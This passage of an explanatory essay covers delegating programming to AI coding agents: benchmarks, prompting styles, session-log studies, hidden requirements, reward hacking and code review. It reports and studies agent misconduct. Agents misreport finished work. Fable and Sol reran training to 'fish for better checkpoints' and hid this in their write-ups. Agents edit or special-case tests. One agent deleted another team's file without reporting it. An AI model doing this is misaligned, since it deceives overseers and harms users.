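In all these benchmarks, the agent works alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) that this is the wrong thing to optimise, because people discover what they want as they go along, so real programming is rarely one-shot. They would like researchers to measure how well an agent understands what the user means, how easily the user can redirect it, how easy its work is to check, and whether it learns from earlier sessions. SWE-bench, for example, includes 850 tasks from one project, the web toolkit Django, but an agent starts each one with no memory of the others.

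Their case is strongest on how well people can check an agent's work. They define an agent's "verifiability" as how often a person's judgement of its work matches the truth. Two agents that each complete 80 of 100 tasks correctly both score 80% on a benchmark, but their users may end up with different numbers of faulty programs. If the first agent explains its work clearly, users might notice 18 of its 20 failures and be left with 2 faulty programs. If the second produces long, confusing patches, users might notice only 5 and be left with 15. Wang and colleagues also show that agents' patches tend to be longer than human patches for the same issues, and the extra length doesn't make them easier to check.

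People usually defend autonomous tests on practical grounds. A study with human participants is slow and expensive, and its result depends on who takes part, so two laboratories can't easily compare their models. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month study describes models that people have already replaced. Wang and colleagues accept that cost is a problem and suggest having language models play the users. Real customers change their minds and forget to mention things, and Wang and colleagues admit that today's simulated users are too cooperative and too much alike.

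Defenders can also argue that the scores track real progress, and the evidence mostly supports them. In METR's March study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than its predecessor both on the tests and in the maintainers' reviews. Later Claude models also wrote better code. The gaps between models were wider on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, but the five models in the table above that were tested on both ranked in the same order. METR itself says that benchmarks are informative, as long as forecasters don't treat them as decisive.

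Benchmark scores are less reliable for choosing between models that are close together. In METR's study, GPT-5's horizon was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's based on test results (39 minutes versus 35), but shorter based on maintainers' judgments (2 minutes versus 4). METR cautions that these estimates are unstable, but it also found GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of the Claude models. A customer who chose GPT-5 for its higher test score might well have spent more time fixing its code.

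A company can get a more relevant number by building its own small benchmark. The billing company could take 20 changes its programmers made last year, give an agent the original requests and the code as it was then, and have the same programmers judge the results. Because the programmers know the unwritten rules, they could check whether the agent followed them. Even 20 good results wouldn't justify giving up review, because an agent that fails one task in seven still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 right in a row.

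## What happens when a whole task is handed over in one prompt

Benchmark tasks come already described, but a user with a new project has to write the description, and can then hand the agent everything at once or split the work into parts. The most direct comparison of these two approaches is a small study with a model that is now very old. More recent evidence comes from logs of real sessions and from tests in which agents build whole applications.

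### Whole tasks or small steps

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in early 2025. The developers worked in sessions of about an hour on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. An issue counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix, sometimes after a few remaining tests or setup steps. They succeeded on 16 issues and dropped four for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the issue was valid. Excluding those four, the success rate was 55%.

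Developers who gave the agent the whole issue succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% for those who split the issue into parts and checked each one. Kumar and colleagues call the first group "one-shot", but it sent an average of 7.0 prompts per issue, against 11.0 for the others, so the 38% isn't a success rate for single prompts. Across both approaches, developers succeeded on only 30% of the issues where they never asked the agent to correct its code.

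The developers chose their own approach, so the gap doesn't prove that splitting a task causes success. One of them handed over small, self-contained issues whole and guided the agent through larger ones. If others did the same, the whole-task group had easier issues, and the real advantage of splitting is bigger than the measured gap. But developers who know a project well may find it easier to divide an issue, and might have succeeded either way. The groups were also small, with 18 issues for developers who split their tasks and 15 for the rest, so a single issue could change a success rate by about six percentage points.

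Splitting a task may have helped partly because it gave developers more chances to tell the agent things it couldn't find out itself. One developer, for example, explained that the project usually doesn't set an upper limit on a version number. Developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied this kind of knowledge, and on 2 of the 7 where they didn't. Those who split their tasks included it in 64% of their requests for code, compared with 47% for those who delegated whole issues.

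Newer models need less guidance on small jobs. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) tested whether agents do better with an explicit agreement about the task, their authority and the conditions for accepting the work. After 64 runs, it concluded that current models don't need such an agreement to succeed on small, well-specified tasks. No study seems to have repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison using developers and a model from late 2026.

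### What session logs record

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Users corrected Claude Code, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50% if interruptions are included. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response).

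This doesn't mean that half of all delegated tasks fail, because many prompts ask for something small, such as an explanation of existing code, and the median turn lasts about 20 seconds. Most users seem to get roughly what they want, but they have to correct the agent along the way. A language model that rated whole sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100.

By September 2026, 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the changes users saved to their projects. Users had left out most of the rest. The April release of *SWE-chat*, with 6,000 sessions, reported 44%. Better agents probably account for some of the increase, but the newer data also cover more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents.

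When the agent wrote virtually all of the code in a session, users kept 65% of its work, a larger share than in other sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that this may be because the code was better or because the users were less careful. These sessions cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines saved, compared with $0.92 when people and agents wrote the code together, and took about twice as long per line. Handing over all the coding didn't make these users more efficient, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

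A second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked at what the complaints were about. It used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to the agent's work. It found 16,118 such episodes after discarding cases that the conversation didn't support, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The table shows the seven main forms of failure, and the percentages add up to more than 100 because one episode can have several.

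| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Expanded a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27% | Built infinite scrolling when the user wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Reported a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that used to work |
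| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed the cache for an error in one file |
| Exceeded the request | 10% | Changed code when the user had only asked a question |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

The most common cause, in 36% of episodes, was that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. An incomplete or ambiguous request was a cause in only 15%, although the share was 44% among misread requests. In another 27%, the cause was unclear from the log. These figures may understate the problem of unstated requirements, because an episode enters the data only if the user objects, and people notice a broken instruction more easily than a missing rule they never thought to mention.

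The same limitation affects the figures on who corrected the agent. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. The agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.5% of these, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Agents catch far more than 3% of their mistakes, because the study leaves out any that they fix before the user objects. It would not have counted the billing agent's first attempt, which added 30 days to the date.

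The agent's final mistake would not show up in the log either. The owner of the billing program would have seen that the crash was gone and closed the session, so the log would look like a success. A customer might complain about the wrong charge date in March, but the complaint would go to the company rather than the agent. SWE-chat also misses many sessions in which the user gave up, because it includes only sessions that developers saved with their code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions ended this way and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 51.

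The studies aren't independent, because Tang and colleagues included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's first release. They report that objections per prompt declined between February 2025 and April 2026. In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

### Requirements that nobody typed

Some failures would remain even if agents followed every instruction and wrote perfect code. Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks an agent to "build a booking site where customers can choose a service and a time". The owner would probably also expect all of the following:

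1. Two customers can't book the same appointment, even if they press the button at the same moment.
2. A haircut takes 30 minutes and a colour treatment takes two hours.
3. Only one of the three stylists does colour treatments.
4. Customers can't book on Mondays or during a stylist's lunch break.
5. Appointments that staff take by telephone also block the calendar.
6. Customers can cancel free of charge until the day before.
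7. A cancelled appointment becomes available to other customers.
8. Customers can't see one another's names or telephone numbers.
9. Appointments stay at the right time when the clocks change.
10. The new site includes the bookings already in the salon's old calendar.

A capable agent will probably prevent double bookings and protect customers' details without being told to. But it can't guess which stylist does colour treatments, and the owner may not think to mention it because everyone at the salon already knows.

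Ten requirements is a modest number. Each of the 100 problem specifications in *JoyFrontBench* (2026) has between 11 and 52 separate criteria, with an average of 26, even though they cover only the front end, the part of an application that users see and click. The specifications are divided into 764 tasks and based on interviews with engineers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

The chance of getting everything right falls quickly as requirements accumulate. If there are n requirements and the agent guesses each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

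pⁿ

If a site has 20 requirements and the agent has a 95% chance of guessing each one correctly, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Sites would average one mistake each, but almost two-thirds would have at least one. Raising the chance on each requirement to 99% would make 82% of sites completely right, so better guessing can help a great deal.

In practice the guesses aren't independent, because one wrong assumption can cause several mistakes. If the agent assumes that the salon has only one stylist, it may get the colour treatments, lunch breaks and number of simultaneous appointments all wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, more sites have none. At one extreme, the agent gets everything right on 95% of sites and everything wrong on the rest. At the other, it makes exactly one mistake on every site, so no site is completely right. The agent guesses each requirement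 correctly 95% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many sites are finished.

The assumption that every requirement is equally easy to guess is also unrealistic. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 17 ordinary requirements right, but only a 50% chance on each of three rules specific to the salon. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99¹⁷ × 0.5³, or about 11%. A more capable agent that never missed an ordinary requirement would still have only a 12.5% chance. If the original agent asked the owner about the three rules instead of guessing, its chance would rise to 84%.

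Users leave out some requirements because they seem too obvious to mention. Willison (2026) quotes a game developer whose team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. Astra made insecure features safe "by turning them off" and marked them to be turned on again later, so nothing in the game worked. The team presumably hadn't thought they needed to ask for the game to keep working. The same developer credits Claude Fable 5 with making the team's highly autonomous way of working possible, so the criticism doesn't come from someone sceptical of agents.

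Project instruction files supply some of what a prompt leaves out. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) studied 91 such files at a global technology company, with roughly 14 rules per project. The rules included looking for existing helper functions before writing new ones, working in small steps, and seeking help when unsure. But most of them describe how to write and check code, so a salon would still need to supply its opening hours and cancellation policy.

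An agent could also ask questions before it starts, although some tests discourage this. *VISTA* (2026), which tests whether agents can build web and mobile applications, instructs them to resolve every ambiguity themselves and counts a run that ends with a question as a failure. This makes the test easier to automate, but a company that tuned its agent for such a test would be rewarding it for guessing. Guessing is fine when the agent is choosing a database but risky when it is setting the salon's cancellation fee.

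### Building whole applications from a description

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can ask questions. They wrote a detailed requirements document for each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, then condensed the documents into vague requests that averaged 276 tokens, about 4% of the full length. The agent had to build the project from the request, but could ask up to 16 questions of a language model that played the customer and had the missing details.

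The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, even though its questions uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements, compared with 70% for Opus. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every test case.

Missing information was only part of the problem. On 50 smaller projects, four of the six models did best when Peng and colleagues gave them the full requirements document, and worse when they got the short request with all the customer's answers attached. A coherent document apparently helped them more than a list of separate answers. Agents also have to remember the information and apply it throughout a large program.

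These results are harsh in that the hidden tests require the program to behave like an existing project, when a real customer might have been happy with a different choice. The models predate Claude Fable 5. The original projects averaged more than 35,000 lines of code, far more than a salon's booking site needs.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models with much fuller specifications. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68% of the hidden tests when it built Python libraries from written descriptions. For another set of programs, the agent could also run the original and compare outputs, much as Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76% of the tests and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 80%.

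The agents often stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on hard tasks, and every time it had stopped right after one of its own checks passed. In one case the agent was rebuilding a database tool, but its tests never connected to a database. On another task it stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling it to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code, raised the pass rate to 75%.

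GPT-6.1 Sol needed this reminder much less. On 16 hard tasks, it worked for an average of 67 minutes before stopping and scored an average of 73.5%, compared with 32 minutes and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So more capable agents close part of the gap by checking their work more thoroughly before they hand it over. But the salon has no original program for them to check against, and they could learn only some of the rules from its old calendar.

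The closest recent counterpart to Kumar and colleagues' comparison replaces the developer with software. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, had agents build 20 web applications in four ways. In each case, the agent received the same description and acceptance tests, which specify what a user should be able to do and what should happen. A separate testing agent then tried the application in a browser. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were as follows:

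| How the agent worked | Score |
|---|---|
| Built everything in one pass, with no testing tools | 67.8% |
| Built one feature at a time, with tests and repairs after each | 84.6% |
| Built everything, then tested and repaired the whole application | 83.2% |
| Decided for itself when to test and repair | 91.5% |

Splitting the work made almost no difference once the agent could test and repair the result, and the agent did best when it organised the work itself. This supports handing over a whole task if the agent has good tests. It also suggests that the 45-point advantage Kumar and colleagues found for splitting could be much smaller today.

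When Qwen3.5, a weaker model, did its own testing, it benefited only from working on one feature at a time. It often mistook working features for broken ones and spent its repair attempts on them. When Sonnet did the testing instead, Qwen3.5 improved with all three methods. An agent that works alone therefore has to be good at judging software as well as writing it.

The scores measure the share of requirements met, not the share of applications finished. With about six requirements per application, a score of 91.5% would leave roughly four in ten applications missing at least one, if failures were independent.

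People had also written down the requirements in advance. When Liang and colleagues had a language model write acceptance tests from the descriptions alone, its tests covered 89% of the human-written ones. Many of the gaps were details that the descriptions didn't specify, such as confirmation messages or the order of items. The user was supposed to review each test suite before any coding began, and could have added the missing details then.

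### How much a design document contributes

The strongest evidence that one request can be enough comes from people using Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) tested it for about five and a half hours on the day of its release and wrote in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the challenge was "finding tasks that it can't do".

Mollick gave Fable a much longer job. Researchers often need to sort messy answers into categories, for instance by how innovative an idea is, and checking how closely an AI's judgements match people's is difficult and expensive. Mollick asked Fable to write a design document for solving this problem and then carry it out. The document was 19 pages long. Fable worked for nine and a half hours and produced what Mollick called "an extremely sophisticated piece of software".

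Fable succeeded using a detailed specification it had written itself. Mollick supplied the problem, an instruction to plan before building, and enough experience of this kind of research to judge the result. A user evidently doesn't always have to type every requirement, even for a large program.

The subject probably helped, because researchers have published a great deal about measuring agreement between people who sort the same material, and Fable could work out many requirements from general knowledge. It could write an equally long document about a salon's booking site, but some of what it wrote about stylists and cancellations would be guesses. The full document in Peng and colleagues' test contained the actual requirements, so its benefit there doesn't show how much an agent gains from writing its own plan.

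One successful run can't show how much of the success came from the document and how much from the model's ability. Mollick could give Fable the same problem several times, with and without the planning step, and have other researchers judge the results. A third set of runs could use a plan that Mollick had corrected, which would show how much the user's knowledge adds.

A design document would help the salon's owner mainly by showing the agent's guesses before they become code. An owner who can't read code can still read "customers may cancel at any time without charge" and change it in a few seconds. Omissions are harder to notice, such as 19 pages about bookings that never mention the telephone.

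## Why people accept the result without checking it

A coding agent ends its work with a message to the user, which is often the only part the user reads. In the billing example, the agent correctly wrote that it had fixed the crash. It didn't mention that some customers would now pay on the wrong day, because it had no information about the rule. An owner who relies on the message has no reason to check further.

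### The agent's closing report

The model that wrote the code also writes the closing report, using the same prompt and test results, so the report is not an independent check. If the model misread the request, it will probably misdescribe the result in the same way.

The more often an agent reports success when its work is wrong, the less a report of success should reassure the user. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right. If it reports success on all 100, the chance that any one result is right stays at 80%. If it reports half of its 20 failures, it reports success on the other 90 tasks, of which 80 are right, so the chance that a reported success is right rises to 89%.

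Some reports are false, and Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misreported its own work in 23% of the episodes in which developers objected. Understanding AI's *What I learned trying seven coding agents* describes an older example, in which the writer played a novice who never looks at code and asked each agent for a website about crashes involving Waymo's self-driving cars. Replit's agent worked for 17 minutes and reported that the site was ready, but it wouldn't load. Lovable's site looked attractive, but every entry in the date column was "N/A". Anyone would notice that a site doesn't load, and most people would eventually notice the missing dates, but a false report about how the site stores passwords could go unnoticed for years.

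Reports can also mislead without containing a false statement. Epoch AI saw this in October 2026, when it tested whether agents could do machine learning research alone. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a training technique that would beat an existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train models) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. For the same training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

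The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. When the agents couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. Suppose a method does nothing, and chance typically moves its score up or down by one point (a standard deviation of one, on a bell curve). The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points too high on average. A company that records several demonstrations and publishes the best one benefits from the same selection effect.

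Both agents recognised the problem in their working notes. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but they had to check every result themselves.

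Inventing a training technique is much harder than building a booking site, and agents may be more likely to inflate a result when they are failing. But they can inflate results in ordinary programming too. If a test fails only some of the time, an agent can rerun it until it passes and then truthfully report that all tests passed.

### Why training can favour finished-looking work

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. For programming tasks, the score often comes from tests, because running millions of them takes little compute.

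The weakness is that a test can give two very different solutions the same score. Suppose the date bug is a training task, and its only test checks that a customer who joined on 31 January pays on 28 February. These three attempts would all get full marks:

- a general rule that handles every month correctly;
- a special line that returns 28 February for this one customer;
- an edit to the test itself, if the harness allows it, so that any date passes.

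Training then reinforces all three, even though the company wants only the first. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this kind of reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Training may affect closing reports in the same way. If the people or models that rate an agent's messages prefer confident summaries to lists of doubts, training will favour confident summaries.

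Developers try to prevent agents from cheating, for instance by hiding tests, protecting test files and penalising any cheating they detect. Detection is difficult, however, because it usually relies on people or language models reading the agent's work, and both make mistakes. Efroni avoids this problem by planting known shortcuts in programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent has used one.

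Telling agents to pass the tests can be enough to make them cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In large projects where agents share their code, catching one bad solution may therefore not stop other agents from copying it.

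### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched a public comparison of models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of reward hacking test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

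In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The user would have seen the extra free space they had asked for.

These are some of the results.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
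| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a user who learns to trust one model can't safely extend that trust to another. Small differences mean less because the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, but it has a commercial interest in the subject because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

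The best results also suggest rapid progress. In the summer of 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two tests differ, so these figures don't measure the improvement, but cheating evidently isn't an unavoidable result of training models on tests. It still isn't rare across the industry. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

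Gray Swan's cheating rates don't show how often an agent's work is wrong. The billing agent got the charge dates wrong without cheating, so someone who chooses the model with the lowest cheating rate still has to look for honest mistakes.

### Automation bias

People also tend to defer to a machine's answer even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and studied it in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students who had only the instruments monitored them better than students who also had a very reliable but not perfect computer aid.

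People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The owner of the billing company could make both mistakes. If the agent doesn't mention March, the owner may never look at the March charge. If the owner does see a charge on 28 March, they may assume the agent had a good reason for it.

People may check a machine's work less carefully when it is more reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, found that people were worse at noticing a system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Checking is boring when it almost never finds a problem, and the people in the experiment had other tasks to do. A developer who has approved forty good changes in a row is in much the same position when reviewing the next one.

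The best-known evidence from programming is now quite old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer security holes.

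Other experiments from the same period found much smaller effects or none. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, a language prone to dangerous memory errors. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024) found that their 25 participants wrote more secure solutions to the harder problems when they had GitHub's Copilot, but found no difference on the easier one.

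The experiments used different tasks and small groups, so they don't settle whether those early assistants made code less secure. None of them tested an agent that runs its own tests, and current models write much better code. Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence may have held up longer than the one about security, because it concerns the user as well as the model. Newer models should write fewer insecure lines, but a better model doesn't teach someone who couldn't spot those lines in 2022 to spot them now.

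### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, who worked on large open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience.

The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including the time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

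Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

People still quote this slowdown, but METR measured it with tools that are now more than a year and a half old. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

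METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

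Models have improved a great deal since then. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't measure how much faster either was than a person working alone, but the result makes the 19% slowdown look even more out of date.

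In a May 2026 survey by METR, respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial. The other respondents may well be right about their speed today. But in 2025, even experts working on code they knew well were wrong to think AI had saved them time, and developers can't judge whether code is correct from how much time they feel they saved.

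That sense of speed may also discourage people from reviewing the result. If an agent finishes in ten minutes what used to take a day, an hour of checking feels like a long delay, even though the job takes far less time than before.

### Code arrives faster than people can read it

Suppose four programmers each write 250 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer can read 250 lines an hour. The team needs four hours of review a day, or one hour per person. If agents let the team produce five times as much code, it needs 20 hours a day, or five hours per person. The programmers can let unread code pile up, produce less, or read less carefully.

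There is evidence that companies are running into this limit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar events. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Coding agents increased the amount of code programmers produced, but the amount of finished software rose by less. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and led to revisions more often, so these firms were evidently still reviewing agents' code and finding things to fix.

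A survey reported in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) also found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, so the findings deserve more caution than Chen and Stratton's.

Programmers disagree about how to handle code review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100. Some programmers want to have other AI systems review code or let agents check their own work. Others worry that reviewing all day will burn people out, that poor contributions will overwhelm volunteer maintainers, or that developers will stop understanding their own software.

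The case for using AI to review large amounts of code is fairly strong, since AI reviewers can read every line and don't get tired. But like the model that wrote the code, they can't know a company's unwritten rules. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on software quality depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. They present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources include companies promoting products and people who may have had a language model write their posts, and probably overrepresent the most vocal early users.

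Their separate analysis of public GitHub projects is more hopeful. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. At least in these projects, people seem to have trusted agents too much at first and then become more careful.

However, the trend depends on what counts as review. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both could be true if more changes reach a reviewer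 but each reviewer looks less closely.

People who can't read code are largely missing from this evidence. Review takes time for a developer, but the salon's owner would have to find a trustworthy programmer and pay for the review, which may cost more than the app did.

Managers can also leave too little time for checking. Suppose a manager sees an agent build a booking site in 20 minutes and gives a programmer one day to deliver a similar site for a real salon. The agent may still need only 20 minutes, but finding out the salon's rules, testing the site and reading the code that handles payments could take three days. The programmer then has a reason to skip the checks, because everyone would notice a missed deadline, while any faults may not appear for months. Nobody seems to have measured how often managers set deadlines this way.

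### When skipping review makes sense

Checking everything would also be a mistake, because review costs money and some errors hardly matter. As a simple rule, review is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of a serious error, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss from using the work unchecked.

Suppose a mistake in the billing program would cost the company $5,000 in refunds and staff time, and a programmer charges $150 to review the change. The owner believes the agent makes a serious error in 2% of such changes, which would make the average loss $100, so the owner sensibly skips the review. But if the true risk is 20%, the average loss is $1,000, and skipping the review is a bad decision. The table also shows the same review for a program whose failure would cost only $50.

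| Chance of a serious error | Loss | Average loss without review | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (what the owner believes) | $5,000 | $100 | $150 | Skip |
| 20% (the true risk) | $5,000 | $1,000 | $150 | Review |
| 2% | $50 | $1 | $150 | Skip |
| 20% | $50 | $10 | $150 | Skip |

With a $5,000 loss, the two choices cost the same when the risk is 3%, since $150 is 3% of $5,000. The owner therefore only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 3%. Reviewers also miss errors, but if this one finds 80% of the serious ones, the review prevents an average loss of $800 when the risk is 20%, still well above its $150 cost. The break-even risk rises only to 3.75%.

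An owner can easily estimate that 2% of an agent's changes have a serious error when the true rate is 20%. This happens if the owner notices only one error in ten. The estimate accurately reflects the errors the owner has seen, so more experience with the agent won't correct it without an occasional thorough check. Reviewing a few randomly chosen changes would give the owner a better estimate, even if most changes don't need review.

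A $150 review isn't worthwhile when a failure would cost $50, even if the program is certain to fail. Someone who has an agent make a page for converting recipe measurements can reasonably use it without reading the code. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's work more often than its accuracy and the stakes justify, so accepting this page unchecked isn't overreliance.

The calculation changes when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the salon's booking site has a 10% chance of leaking customers' details, and a leak would cost the salon $1,000 and its customers $4,000 in total. The salon's own average loss is $100, so an owner who counts only that would skip a $150 review. With the customers' losses included, the average loss is $500 and the review is worthwhile. The customers, however, don't know that the owner is making this choice.

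## What unreviewed deployment has led to, and which checks catch the faults

Security researchers have identified thousands of apps that expose customers' details to strangers. A salon owner, for example, could publish a booking site with this kind of leak and might never find out. In other incidents, agents connected to live data deleted it. Reading an app's code can reveal a leak before any customer uses the app, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletions, because the agents caused them by running commands while they worked.

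### Why a leaking app looks finished

Many of the leaks involve Supabase, a service that hosts databases for web apps. The visitor's browser requests data straight from the database, and each request carries a public key that identifies the app. Anyone can find this key in the page's code. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, an account of one such leak by the cloud security company Wiz, exposing the key is safe as long as the database has rules, called row-level security, that limit which rows each visitor may read. Without these rules, anyone who has the key can read the whole database.

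Suppose the salon's database holds 800 bookings, two of them for a customer named Ana. When Ana opens the "My bookings" page, her browser requests the bookings under her name. She could use her browser's developer tools to copy that request, remove her name and send it again. The table shows how many bookings the database would return.

| Request | No rules | Any logged-in customer may read bookings | Customers may read only their own bookings |
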